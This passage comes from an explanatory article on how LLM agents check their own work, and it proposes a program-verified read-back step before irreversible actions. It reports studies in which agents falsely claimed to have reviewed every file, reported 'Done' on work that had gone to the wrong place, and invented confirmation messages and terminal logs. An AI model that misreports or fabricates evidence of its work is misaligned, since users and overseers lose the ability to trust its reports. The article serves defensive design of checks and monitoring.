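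Self-checking was still useful. When a check reported an error, there was one about 93 per cent of the time, and success rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first solution and the last. Training can improve self-checking. Luo and colleagues had a small model write a solution and a stronger model test and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's testing and repairs. Success rose by 10 to 17 points across three models.

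A model that only rereads its own reasoning lacks the evidence that an agent at a command line can get by running its program. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that one round of self-checking changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger and contrasts self-correction with checking by a sound outside verifier. However, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training made even small models much more accurate at judging their own solutions.

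### Reports of checks that never happened

When an agent ticks its own list, it may tick items it has not done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. They compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had read even one line.

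| Model | Opened every file | Of the rest: claimed a full review | Of the rest: did not mention the gap | Of the rest: admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

About four in five incomplete reviews were therefore misleading. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file.

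Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates probably overstate how often it occurs in everyday work. They used an AI judge to classify the reports, but the judge received the list of unopened files from the log, so it did not have to rely on the agent's claims about which files it had read.

Reports from other kinds of work show similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 of the false claims in its sample, or 69 per cent, as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case an agent pushed its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, none of which checked where the changes had gone.

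An agent may also invent the evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and reported a confirmation message that did not appear in the tool's output. It then created calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counted 86 incidents in which coding assistants falsely claimed to have done something and 53 in which they forged evidence, such as terminal logs. A program that verifies a checklist should therefore read the original log, because a copy in the agent's report may be false.

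### A read-back before acting

Pointing and calling suggests a check for agents that combines a fresh look, a written statement and a comparison by a program. In the database example, where the user has asked for a trial run on the live database, it could work like this:

1. The agent proposes the call, and a program holds it.
2. The agent asks the server which database the connection reaches.
3. The agent writes down what it found and what the task requires: "Connected to the test copy. The task requires the live database."
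4. The program compares the first statement with the server's reply in its own log, and the second with the request the user approved. It then compares the two values with each other.
5. If everything agrees, the program runs the call immediately. Otherwise, it returns the mismatch to the agent.

Here the call fails at step 4, because the test copy is not the live database. The final comparison is essential because an accurate reading alone would not expose the slip, as with the pilot's "flaps, 7". Like the human checks, the procedure would not catch a mistake in the request.

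No published experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure. The case for it is an inference from tests of its parts.

#### Which record to trust

The clearest of those tests compared two ways for a program to check whether a record has changed since an agent last read it. A database can give each record a version number that rises with every change, and the program can refuse the agent's action if the number has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested this with 3,456 proposed actions from three small models. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9 per cent of decisions when the program relied on the version number the model had written, and in none when it relied on its own note of the number the model had been shown. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 44 per cent of its proposals. Sometimes the record had meanwhile changed to that number,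 so the check passed even though the model had seen an older version.

The agent's statement should never replace the program's own record. The program should also check the facts that matter to the action. In tests with harmless changes, such as an update to an audit field, checking the version number blocked 80 per cent of safe actions, while checking the safety conditions blocked none. But a list of conditions covers only what its author thought of, and the check missed all five dangers that the researchers left off the list.

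*Mind the Gap* (2025) advises agents to confirm the state immediately before acting, or to combine the check and the action in one step, so that the reading does not go out of date. The program should therefore run the call as soon as the values agree.

#### What carries over from pointing

If the program holds both values, it can block a wrong call without any statement from the agent. Requiring the statement is worthwhile only if it makes the agent more likely to act correctly, or reveals a false belief that would cause errors in later steps. Explanations of why pointing and calling helps people give some idea of whether the statement would do either.

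The fresh query takes the place of directed gaze. Its advantage over pointing is that the log records whether the agent made the query. But an agent can look without noticing, as Xu and colleagues' agents did with the renamed calendar field.

Writing out the current rule may help an agent keep following it, as saying "proceed" may help a driver. The effect on agents has some experimental support. In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) made a customer-service agent answer set questions before it acted, including some that required it to repeat the relevant rule. The agent passed 90.2 per cent of tests, compared with 86.1 per cent when it reasoned freely and 81.5 per cent when it answered directly. The difference between the first two is fewer than four of the 87 test cases. The researchers were also testing their own product, on versions of GPT-4o that are now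 old, and they did not test their explanation that repeating a rule strengthens the model's attention to it.

Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-235B succeeded in 70 per cent of episodes when it kept its own unverified written record of the project, and in 55 per cent when it received an accurate checklist. They suggest that writing down the state of a task influences a model more than reading it. However, the result was reversed on their benchmark for judging the right moment to act.

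Holding a model's call for 2.5 seconds, as the New York hospitals did with orders, would change nothing, because the model does no work while it waits. Writing a statement does give the model more computation before it acts, so a fair test would compare the statement with free reasoning of equal length. Karov and colleagues came close to this in the part of their system that decided which rules applied. There, the set questions produced 29 per cent less text than free reasoning and gave better results (84.2 against 80.9 per cent), so extra length cannot explain that gain.

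The explanation that pointing-and-calling works by engaging several senses applies only loosely to AI agents. An agent that reads and writes text doesn't get a second view of the database by describing it. The program's comparison gives an independent chance to catch a mismatch, though this is an inference from the design. The arousal explanation has no evident counterpart, since a model does not become drowsy.

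The statement could become a routine. After 20 changes to the test copy, the session contains 20 lines reading "connected to the test copy", and an agent that tends to repeat its earlier calls may write the line again regardless of the server's reply. But the program would detect any mismatch between the line and the log. The extra query and text still take time, so it makes sense to reserve the procedure for actions that are hard to undo.

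### When the checker is the same model

A program that compares two values won't repeat the model's habitual errors. But some checklist items need judgment, such as whether a summary is fair to its sources. The easiest checker for these is a second copy of the agent's own model, which is likely to make the same errors. Zhang and colleagues used the agent's own model to match requests to steps. When the model misread a request, the agent followed a confidently worded but wrong instruction and missed the correct step.

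Having agents delegate part of the work does not solve this. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate to others, the agents more often opened every file. But they still failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of incomplete reviews, depending on the model. According to Anthropic documentation they quote, Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims to the user without verifying them.

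Giving the checker different evidence may reduce the dependence. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (2025) uses a checking model that is given only the files a task should have produced, so the agent's account of its work cannot influence the check. A model from another developer may also help, though it may share some errors with the agent. Planting errors could show how much dependence remains. Some items don't need a second model, because a short program can check them, for example by listing the files an agent never opened.
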